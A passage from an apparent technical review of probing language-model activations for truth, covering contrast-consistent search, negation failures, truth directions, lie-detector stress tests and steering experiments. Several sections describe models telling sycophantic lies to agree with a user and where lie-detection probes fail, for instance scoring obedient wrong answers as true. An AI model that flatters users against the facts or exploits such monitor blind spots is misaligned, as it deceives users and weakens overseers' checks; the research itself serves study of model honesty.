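The first loss term is small when the probabilities the probe gives to "Yes" and "No" add up to something close to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimise this term, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. A probe that always outputs zero would minimise the second term, but the first penalises it. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

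Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of the questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the label-free method recovered only part of the information a linear probe could find.

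In another test, Burns and colleagues started the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to try to make the model imitate the errors. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, so the model's activations seem to have still carried the right answer when its output was wrong. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from copying mistakes.

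A deeper problem is that neither loss depends on which statements are true. Any property that belongs to exactly one version in each pair, such as being the answer a particular character in the passage would give, would minimise both losses. The losses also do not determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related criticism that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be the model's knowledge.

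### A second direction that flips with negation

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain geometrically why probes fitted only on affirmative sentences often fail on negated ones. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in models from the Gemma and Llama families. A general truth direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The second direction depends on polarity, so true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones.

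The arrangement can be written as a sum:

activation ≈ average + τ·t_G + τπ·t_P

Here t_G is the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-dependent one. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while π is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2), and measure activations from the average:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Probe fitted on affirmative statements | Probe fitted on all four |
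|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The difference of means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 4). A probe with these weights classifies both of them correctly but misclassifies both negated statements. If the probe is fitted on all four statements, the polarity-dependent parts cancel out. The difference of means is then (2, 0), which points along the general direction, and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

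The outcome depends on which direction is longer. If t_P were (0, 0.5), even a probe fitted only on affirmative statements would classify the negated ones correctly. Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of the two directions shifts across the layers of their Llama model. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had made their measurements, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction became dominant and the polarity-dependent one weakened. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is probably a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

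Bürger and colleagues built a classifier around the general direction. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was about 94% accurate on simple statements and about 95% accurate on lies a model told in realistic scenarios, although the conference abstract gives 82% for the lies. In the same summary, logistic regression scored 79% on those scenarios and Contrast-Consistent Search scored 73%. In reply to a reader, Bürger accepted that the general direction might still be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every kind of statement.

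### True, false and neither

All of these probes sort statements into two classes, true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) argues that earlier work makes three mistaken assumptions, one of which is that two classes are enough. A model may have no information about whether a statement is true, but a two-class probe still labels it true or false.

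The second assumption they criticize is that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for treating it as false. A probe's scores also don't measure how confident the model is. In the worked example, the function σ would convert the false statement's score of −4 to a probability of about 2%. Multiplying every weight and b by ten would leave every classification unchanged but reduce that probability to practically zero.

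The third assumption is that the signal is at the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until the word "Latvia". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that earlier kinds of probes still confidently classified words such as "the" and "city" as true or false.

One study tested a different approach on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, including both pre-trained models and versions tuned for chat. The researchers collected affirmative and negated statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. For a third class, alongside true and false statements, they invented names, checked that these did not already exist, and wrote sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

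The sAwMIL probe examines the activations of every token in a sentence and picks out the few that carry the strongest signal. During fitting, it picks only from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". It has three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and "neither" statements, and each separates its own class from the other two. A separate set of statements then determines how strong a score must be for the probe to assign a label. If the scores leave more than one label possible, or none, the probe abstains.

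Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let three two-class probes abstain in a similar way, including a difference-of-means probe and the one by Bürger and colleagues. These probes did moderately well on the kind of statement they were fitted on and worse on other kinds, and they often labelled statements about invented places and drugs as confidently true or false. The sAwMIL probe did better on both counts. Part of this success may come from the strangeness of the invented names, because a classifier that only detected unfamiliar words could also pick out these statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that statements about invented things are only stand-ins for real gaps in a model's knowledge.

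They also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsity as opposites. If models did, the direction that marks true statements would point exactly away from the one that marks false statements. The two directions that sAwMIL found were far from exact opposites. A measure of how many independent directions they span was 1.93, where a single axis would give a value close to 1 and the maximum is 2.

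This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each direction separates one class from the other two. If true statements lay at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" ones at (0, 1), truth and falsity would be exact opposites. But the direction from the average of the other two classes to the true statements would be (1.5, −0.5), and for the false statements it would be (−1.5, −0.5). These directions fail to be opposite only because the "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from how the classifiers divide up the statements. This does not affect the finding that a third class can be told apart from the other two.

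### What decoding can show

A sentence such as "Lima is in Peru" does not contain evidence that it is true. A probe that computes a weighted sum, with weights learned from sentences about other cities, cannot have learned where Lima is. When such a probe succeeds, the model must already have combined the sentence with information stored in its parameters and represented the result in a form that simple arithmetic can recover. This also holds for Azaria and Mitchell's more powerful classifier, which had about a million weights but could not have learned facts about chemical elements from sentences about cities and animals.

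Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call this first standard "correlation", and a probe that detects only a truth-correlated feature can meet it. To test whether models also use the information, they gave each model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and steered its last activation forwards or backwards along a probe's direction. They then compared how much the probability changed for the correct ending and for a random ending of the same length, so that a shift that affected all words equally would not count.

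On their standardised measure, the effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's truth direction and 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction. The direction from Bürger and colleagues' method scored 0.41, almost as high as sAwMIL's, although it was clearly worse at classifying statements as true or false. A direction's accuracy as a classifier therefore does not reliably predict how strongly it affects what the model writes.

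## Transfer tests: truth or something that goes with it

A probe that correctly separates true from false statements about cities may have found only a property that correlates with truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, easy to confirm online or typical of an encyclopedia. Researchers use transfer tests to distinguish these properties from truth.

### Why clean labels hide the difference

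Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven rival properties in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Several concern what people think, such as "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". Others combine truth with a feature of the wording, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". A few are broader than truth, such as "true or asserted in textbooks".

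High accuracy does little to rule out these rival properties. If one differs from truth on only ten of 1,000 test statements, a probe that detects it perfectly will score 99%, and only those ten statements could show that the probe isn't detecting truth.

Researchers make this problem worse when they take care to use only undisputed labels. They leave out sentences such as "France is hexagonal" and predictions about how a higher minimum wage would affect employment. The remaining sentences are mostly ones that informed people already agree on. If a label is wrong, a probe for common belief can even outscore a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that in Azaria and Mitchell's data, the common but doubtful belief that humans have five senses is labeled true.

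### The negation test of 2023

In June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 60 layers, and first trained it on every topic except the one they were testing. In a second round, they added all the affirmative statements to the training data, including those whose negations they were testing, along with negations from one other topic.

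| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth-last layer | Eighth-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Negated facts, negations about companies in training | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Negated statements about companies, no negations in training | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Negated statements about companies, negated facts in training | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

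Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than guessing, which would give an accuracy of about 0.5. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the affirmative version, or roughly 18% of the time. Actual accuracy was around 40%, so the word did affect the scores, but far less than it affects truth. Adding negations from another topic to the training data brought accuracy only slightly above guessing.

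Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Burns and colleagues' label-free method on pairs of statements and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the method cannot score below 50%. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative sentences an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average below 0.04, regardless of which were true.

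These results show that a probe can transfer well between topics without detecting truth. They do not rule out a truth signal in LLaMA 30B that a better probe could find, and they come from three late layers of that one early model.

### More capable models

Later studies mostly report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. It does not depend on where the probe puts its dividing line between true and false. A probe that ranks every true statement above every false one has an AUROC of 1, even if all the scores fall below that line and the probe labels everything false.

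In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the failure on negations comes from the model more than from the probe. They fitted four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the corresponding negations, across six topics and eight Llama models. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its chat-tuned version. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

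Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold, and they used only one layer of each model. Still, their results make it unlikely that probes always depend on the absence of negation.

The same study found other kinds of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to exam and trivia questions. Of the model's own answers to the trivia questions, 55% were right, compared with 64% of those that one probe classified as true. When the prompt for the exam questions included wrongly answered examples, the probes did about as well as when all the examples were correct. This counts against the idea that the probes only detect whether an answer continues the pattern in the prompt.

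### Layers and harder tasks

In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues showed that the result of the negation test also depends on the layer. They studied two Llama and two Gemma models with roughly two to nine billion parameters, and mainly reported results for Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes fitted on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements correctly. Bao and colleagues had tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the polarity-dependent signal is still about as strong as the general one. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore be due to which layers were tested.

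Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks to find where transfer fails. Six are about cities: single facts, negated facts, two facts joined by "and", and claims about how many of two, five or six listed cities are in a given country. The other three are calculations with one, two or three operations.

At layer 25, probes fitted on single facts transferred well to negated and joined facts, but poorly to counting over longer lists. A probe fitted on two-city counts had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, while one fitted on five-city counts reached 0.82. The drop began at three cities, possibly because the model can check two cities individually without counting. Probes fitted on calculations with one operation also did much worse on those with two or three.

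These failures are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer the questions. If a model cannot count the cities, even a perfect truth probe would have nothing to detect. But the 0.82 shows that the activations carried some information about the right count, and the probe fitted on two-city counts missed most of it.

Transfer from arithmetic to geography worked better. A probe fitted on calculations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of statement about cities. This is some evidence against the idea that probes detect only what people often write or believe, because few people have written or considered "83 × 47 = 3,901". Probes may still be detecting what a competent person would accept.

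Probe directions also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes fitted with this added text pointed in almost unrelated directions to probes fitted without it in many layers. Probes fitted without the question sometimes failed when it was present.

### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

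A failed transfer may mean that a model has no general truth direction, or that the researchers fitted the probe on too narrow a set of statements to find one. In February 2026, Ying and colleagues proposed that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one. A probe fitted on a single domain may pick up a mixture of them.

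They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Paris is the capital of France"
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, in which the model judges whether a described action is wrong

Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message in which the user, a supposed expert, favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, which they counted as sycophantic lies. For the second set, which they call "expectation-inverted", they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and followed this instruction with either a true or a false statement. They counted the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

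Probes fitted on any of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four. The AUROC from definitional to empirical statements, for example, was 0.99, but on both sets of lies it was only about 0.55. A probe fitted on all the data together did well on every set, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general direction exists. But because of how they labelled the expectation-inverted set, its output must depend on what the user asked for as well as on literal truth.

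The failure on sycophantic lies partly comes from post-training. Probes fitted on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the 70-billion-parameter model before post-training, and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others do not. The usual measure of whether two probes point the same way is the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This measure can mislead, because activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. They therefore weighted it by how the activations vary:

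similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Their weighted similarity is 0.995, because the second number hardly varies and both probes give the first the same weight.

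The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly to be expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe is almost perfect on those statements, another with closely correlated scores will also do well. But the comparison shows that a low ordinary cosine, such as the one Poulis and colleagues found between prompts, is weak evidence that a model has separate notions of truth.

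### Separating general directions from specific ones

To isolate general directions, Ying and colleagues first fit a probe on all domains together. They then remove its direction from every activation:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activation and v is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. For instance, if v is (1, 0), the activation (5, 3) becomes (0, 3), and linear probes can no longer use the first number. They fit a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat. After removing the general directions and others that only some domains share, they fit probes on each domain separately.

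The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the domain. Each domain-specific direction was accurate in its own domain but mostly near chance in the others. A further analysis suggested that most of the truth-related information is in intermediate directions, which three to six domains share.

The domain-specific directions also worked better for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of an incorrect answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect one's by about 5% on average (0.05 in log ratio), while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log ratio). The general direction made both answers more likely, but it increased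 the incorrect answer's probability by a larger factor.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Their simpler explanation is that the questions were all factual, while the general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy. The effects are small, and the direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

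### Setting truth against obedience and likelihood

Testing transfer to a new topic cannot reveal a rival property that goes with truth in both topics. A stricter test uses true examples that lack the rival property and false examples that have it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for three properties.

To separate truth from likelihood, the researchers filled the prompt with wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which made another false answer the likely continuation. To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they told the model to play someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so. To separate truth from obedience, they asked for a sum in square brackets, then compared the right number in the wrong brackets with the wrong number in the right brackets.

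On Llama 3.3 70B, a standard truth probe fitted on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words had an AUROC of 0.98 on the likelihood test, 0.62 on the character test and 0.07 on the obedience test. So the probe was not simply detecting likely text, but it nearly always scored an obedient wrong answer higher than a disobedient right one. Almost all the other existing probes also scored far below 0.5 on the obedience test.

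Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe that had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three tests. Its training data included questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the true answer was not always the obedient one. They acknowledge that this makes success on these tests unsurprising. A better test used 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. When the correct answer and the character's answer both followed the same character prompt, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the standard truth probe.

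Other rival explanations probably remain. In Gemma 4, an earlier lie-detection probe scored near-perfectly on the three tests for likelihood, character beliefs and obedience, but its AUROC was only 0.17 on the test with the 15 characters. None of the three properties seems to explain that failure.

### Relabelling fictional and invented statements

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) changed the labels instead of the test statements. They fitted a probe to separate true statements from all others, including false statements and statements about well-known fiction or invented things. Then they relabeled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, refitted the probe, and counted how many of the original true statements it had accepted before but now rejected.

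| Domain | Truths lost after relabelling invented statements | Truths lost after relabelling fictional statements |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medical treatments | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% |

These figures are shares of all true test statements, combined across sixteen open models. For word definitions, the original probe had accepted only about 70% of the true statements, so relabelling the invented words removed almost half of its correct acceptances.

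Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps determine how stable a model's truth judgements are. They found that activations for invented statements lie close to those for factual ones, while activations for familiar fiction form a more distinct group. But the experiment changed only the labels and the probe, not the models. The two kinds of relabelling also differed in size. The word definitions data had 3,500 invented statements, 2,448 fictional ones and 2,469 true ones, so invented statements made up most of the relabelled class. This could explain part of the large shift.

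Dies and colleagues also ran a test without probes, in which they put 100 fictional or invented statements into the prompt as things to believe. The invented statements again changed more of the models' judgements, although the gap was smaller. For city locations, the models stopped accepting 36% of the true statements after invented statements and 26% after fictional ones.

### Truth and widespread belief

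Together, these tests make some of the rival explanations unlikely. At suitable layers of capable models, probes can distinguish true statements from false ones when the statements are negated, across several subjects and sentence forms, and when the prompt makes a false answer more likely. Obedience is a serious problem for most existing probes, but better training data can reduce it. Familiarity may still affect the results, especially for statements about things the model has never encountered.

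Widespread belief is much harder to rule out, because most of the tests don't separate it from truth. Ying and colleagues generated their empirical statements by asking another model for uncontroversial "basic, widely-known facts". Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model, in its default role, answered in line with accepted fact. Bao and colleagues concede that probes probably detect an overlap between truth and what people widely accept, since models learn by imitating human text.

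Transfer to fiction gives some support to this rival explanation. Peter Pan does not exist, so "Peter Pan can fly" is not literally true. If a probe fitted on real facts classifies the sentence as true, the probe may be detecting the accepted answer in a given context. A defender of the truth reading could reply that the sentence is short for "In the story, Peter Pan can fly", which is true.

One way to separate truth from belief is to test false statements that people once believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote statements for 15 historical characters, including general types and real people such as Darwin. Some statements were false but accepted at the time, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Others were falsehoods on the same topics that people would have rejected even then. After Llama 3.3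 70B was trained to play the characters, the once-accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. This was only 0.05 higher than before training. Truths that the characters would also have accepted scored 0.86.

So the probe did not simply adopt the character's beliefs. But the experiment separates truth only from past belief. Scientists today also deny that the aether exists, so a probe for current scientific opinion would give much the same results.

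*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested truth probes on models that had been given false facts, either in training or in a prompt. The probes often classified multiple-choice answers that matched those false facts as true. This does not prove that the probes detect something other than truth, because any system that represents truth can be wrong. A person who has read the same falsehood in many places may sincerely believe it. The informative cases are those in which a model has enough information to work out both what is true and that most people believe otherwise.

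### A test set that would separate them

Such a test set should contain equal numbers of statements in four groups, one for each combination of truth and popular belief. The last column gives invented average scores for a probe whose dividing line is at zero.

| Example | True | Most people believe it | Specialists accept it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
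| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | yes | no | −1 |
| Rome is in Peru | no | no | no | −5 |

Researchers should use a survey to find out what most people believe, since their guesses may be wrong. The statements should be similar in length and style across the groups, and the probe's training data should contain no popular misconceptions. Researchers should also check that the model can answer each question correctly and can say what most people think. Otherwise a failure may only reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

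They should then report each group separately. The probe in the example puts all four averages on the correct side of zero, but belief still has a large effect on its scores. This becomes clear from the equation:

score = 3T + 2B

T is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and B is 1 for statements that most people believe and −1 for the rest. Truth has only one and a half times as much influence as popular belief. A probe that detected belief alone would be right only when popular belief matches the truth, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

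Even this test would leave one alternative to truth, specialist opinion, because the two have identical columns. Researchers can rarely find real statements on which they differ, since researchers usually rely on specialists to learn what is true.

Researchers could, however, construct such cases. They could simulate the history of an invented town and train a small model on documents about it. In the simulation, a bridge opened in 1913, but 900 documents, including the town's official histories, give the date as 1911. Ten others contain construction records and dated letters that together imply 1913. The researchers would fit a probe on uncontested facts about the town and test it on both dates.

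If the probe scored 1911 as true, that would be evidence that it detects what most sources or the recognised authorities say, provided the model could work out the correct date from the records. If it scored 1913 as true, neither widespread belief nor expert opinion could explain the result. The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues found in their small transformer would favour 1911, the more frequent date.

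## Interventions: whether truth directions affect what models say

Even if a probe passed every transfer test, the model might not use the information that the probe detects. Herrmann and Levinstein make use one of their conditions for belief, and researchers test for it with steering and related interventions.

### How a signal can be readable but unused

Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, both 1 for true statements and both −1 for false ones. When a user asks whether a statement is true, the later layers use only the first number, and the model answers "true" if it is positive. A researcher happens to fit a probe that reads only the second number. The probe is always right, but the number it reads has no effect on the answer. This becomes clear when the researcher takes a false statement and changes one number at a time:

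| Change | Activation | Probe's label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | false | "false" |
| Add 2 to the second number | (−1, 1) | true | "false" |
| Add 2 to the first number | (1, −1) | false | "true" |

Besides adding to an activation, researchers can remove a direction from it or swap part of it for the corresponding part from another statement.

Almost any large change will disturb a model's output, so these experiments need controls, such as changes of the same size in random directions. It also helps to test whether the intervention can switch the model's answers both from true to false and from false to true, because one that just made the model answer "false" to everything would seem to work on true statements but fail on false ones. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a recent review, singles out Marks and Tegmark's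 two-way experiment for this reason, as more specific evidence that a model uses a direction than a probe's accuracy could be.

### The statements and the likelihood control

Marks and Tegmark studied three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used templates to generate simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of two numbers, because the models very probably had the information to judge such statements. They also negated the statements about cities and Spanish words, and joined pairs of statements about cities with "and" or "or".

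They took care to remove simple cues. For example, they chose the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. In the sentences joined with "and", each half had about a 71% chance of being true, so the whole sentence was true about half the time.

In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly. This held for logistic regression, the difference of means and Burns and colleagues' label-free method. Probes generally transferred better when their training data included opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than", for the same reason that adding negated statements helps.

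To separate truth from likelihood, Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on 10,000 passages of text that made no factual claim. Each passage ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Among negated statements, the likely ones are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The truth probes therefore detect something other than how likely the text is.

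### Locating the relevant activations

Marks and Tegmark first had to find the tokens and layers where an intervention might affect the model's output. They gave the model two statements labelled "TRUE" and "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the activations.

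Next, they ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the Toronto prompt. If the replacement made "TRUE" more probable, that activation carried information that affected the answer.

Three groups of activations had a large effect. One was above the name of the city and probably represented the city itself. Another was at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. The third was above the end of the statement and its full stop, in the early to middle layers. Since this third group comes after the whole statement and affects the label, Marks and Tegmark supposed that it represents whether the statement is true. They fitted their probes and intervened there. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the full stop had this role for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

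### Making a model treat false statements as true

In their main experiment, Marks and Tegmark applied truth directions fitted on one kind of statement to another kind. The prompt gave two labelled examples about Spanish words and then a third statement for the model to label. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it once to the average activations for false statements would give the same probe score as the average activations for true statements.

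Their measure of the effect starts from the difference between two output probabilities:

D = P("TRUE") − P("FALSE")

The normalised indirect effect then compares the change in D with the natural gap between true and false statements:

effect (false to true) = (D for false statements after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises the average for the false ones to 0.3, the effect is (0.3 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.7. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For steering true statements toward "FALSE", the formula is the same with true and false swapped.

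| Statements used to fit the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
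| Cities and their negations | Label-free | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Label-free | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
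| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best direction came from statements about cities and their negations, yet it almost reversed the 13-billion-parameter model's labels for statements about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the model uses something general along this direction when it labels statements. In this model, the three kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but the difference-of-means directions had much larger effects.

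A more accurate probe can also have a smaller effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction fitted only on "larger than" statements had effects of 0.71 and 0.79. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but reduced the effects to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

The last row is a problem for the claim that these effects are about truth. The direction that separates likely from unlikely text classifies true and false statements poorly, yet steering with it still closed about 70% of the gap from false to true in both models. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated in the Spanish statements. To check, researchers could remove from each direction the part it shares with the other and steer with what remains. If the model uses truth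 to label statements, the truth direction should keep most of its effect after this change, and the likelihood direction should lose most of its own.

Later work has repeated the basic finding in other models. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along difference-of-means directions switched almost all "True" and "False" labels, except in a Qwen model, where it worked fully on only some of the data. These results use the best combination of layer and steering strength, so they show how well steering can work rather than its typical effect.

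### Inference-time intervention

Labelling a statement is a narrow task. A few months before Marks and Tegmark's experiments, Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) tried to make models' free-form answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

A model's attention mechanism consists of many separate parts, called heads, which each move different information between tokens. Li and colleagues fitted a probe on the output of every head in LLaMA-7B. Most heads were close to useless, but the best probe classified 83% of answers correctly. They picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each one while the model wrote its answer:

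new output = old output + α × σ × (truth direction)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along its truth direction, and the researchers set α to 15. They applied the same shift for every token.

With directions fitted on a small share of the questions, the proportion of truthful answers rose from 32% to 49%. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the main score, which rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, also requires answers to be informative. For Alpaca, which is based on LLaMA-7B, this score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. The choice of direction again mattered, since in a comparison on LLaMA-7B the score was 42.3% with the difference of means, 34.8% with the probe's own weights and 31.2% with random directions, about the same as with no intervention.

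In Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of informative answers from about 93% to 84%. Stronger interventions produced more "I have no comment" answers. The intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's average loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so it typically gave the actual next token about half as much probability as before.

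The method was also less effective than putting worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, a much simpler method. The examples raised the main score to 49.5%, and adding the intervention raised it to only 51.4%. On three other sets of questions, the intervention improved multiple-choice accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues report that probes of LLaMA-7B were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and conclude that the model contains information about truth that its answers do not reflect. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because a probe only has to classify an answer it is given, and guessing would be right about half the time.

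The intervention may also have made the models more cautious instead of drawing on information about truth. Caution can raise scores on TruthfulQA, because the obvious answer is often a misconception. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that seems to affect whether the model attempts an answer, not the information behind it. Pushing the model's activations along this direction made it begin most of its invented answers with the opening words of a refusal, and about a third of these answers became actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing any activations, produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the opposite way made the model answer questions it had declined, mostly wrongly, but left its correct answers intact.

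The model also improved slightly on the three other sets of questions, where it had to choose between fixed answers and could not decline. This suggests that caution is not the full explanation.

### How an accurate probe can find the wrong direction

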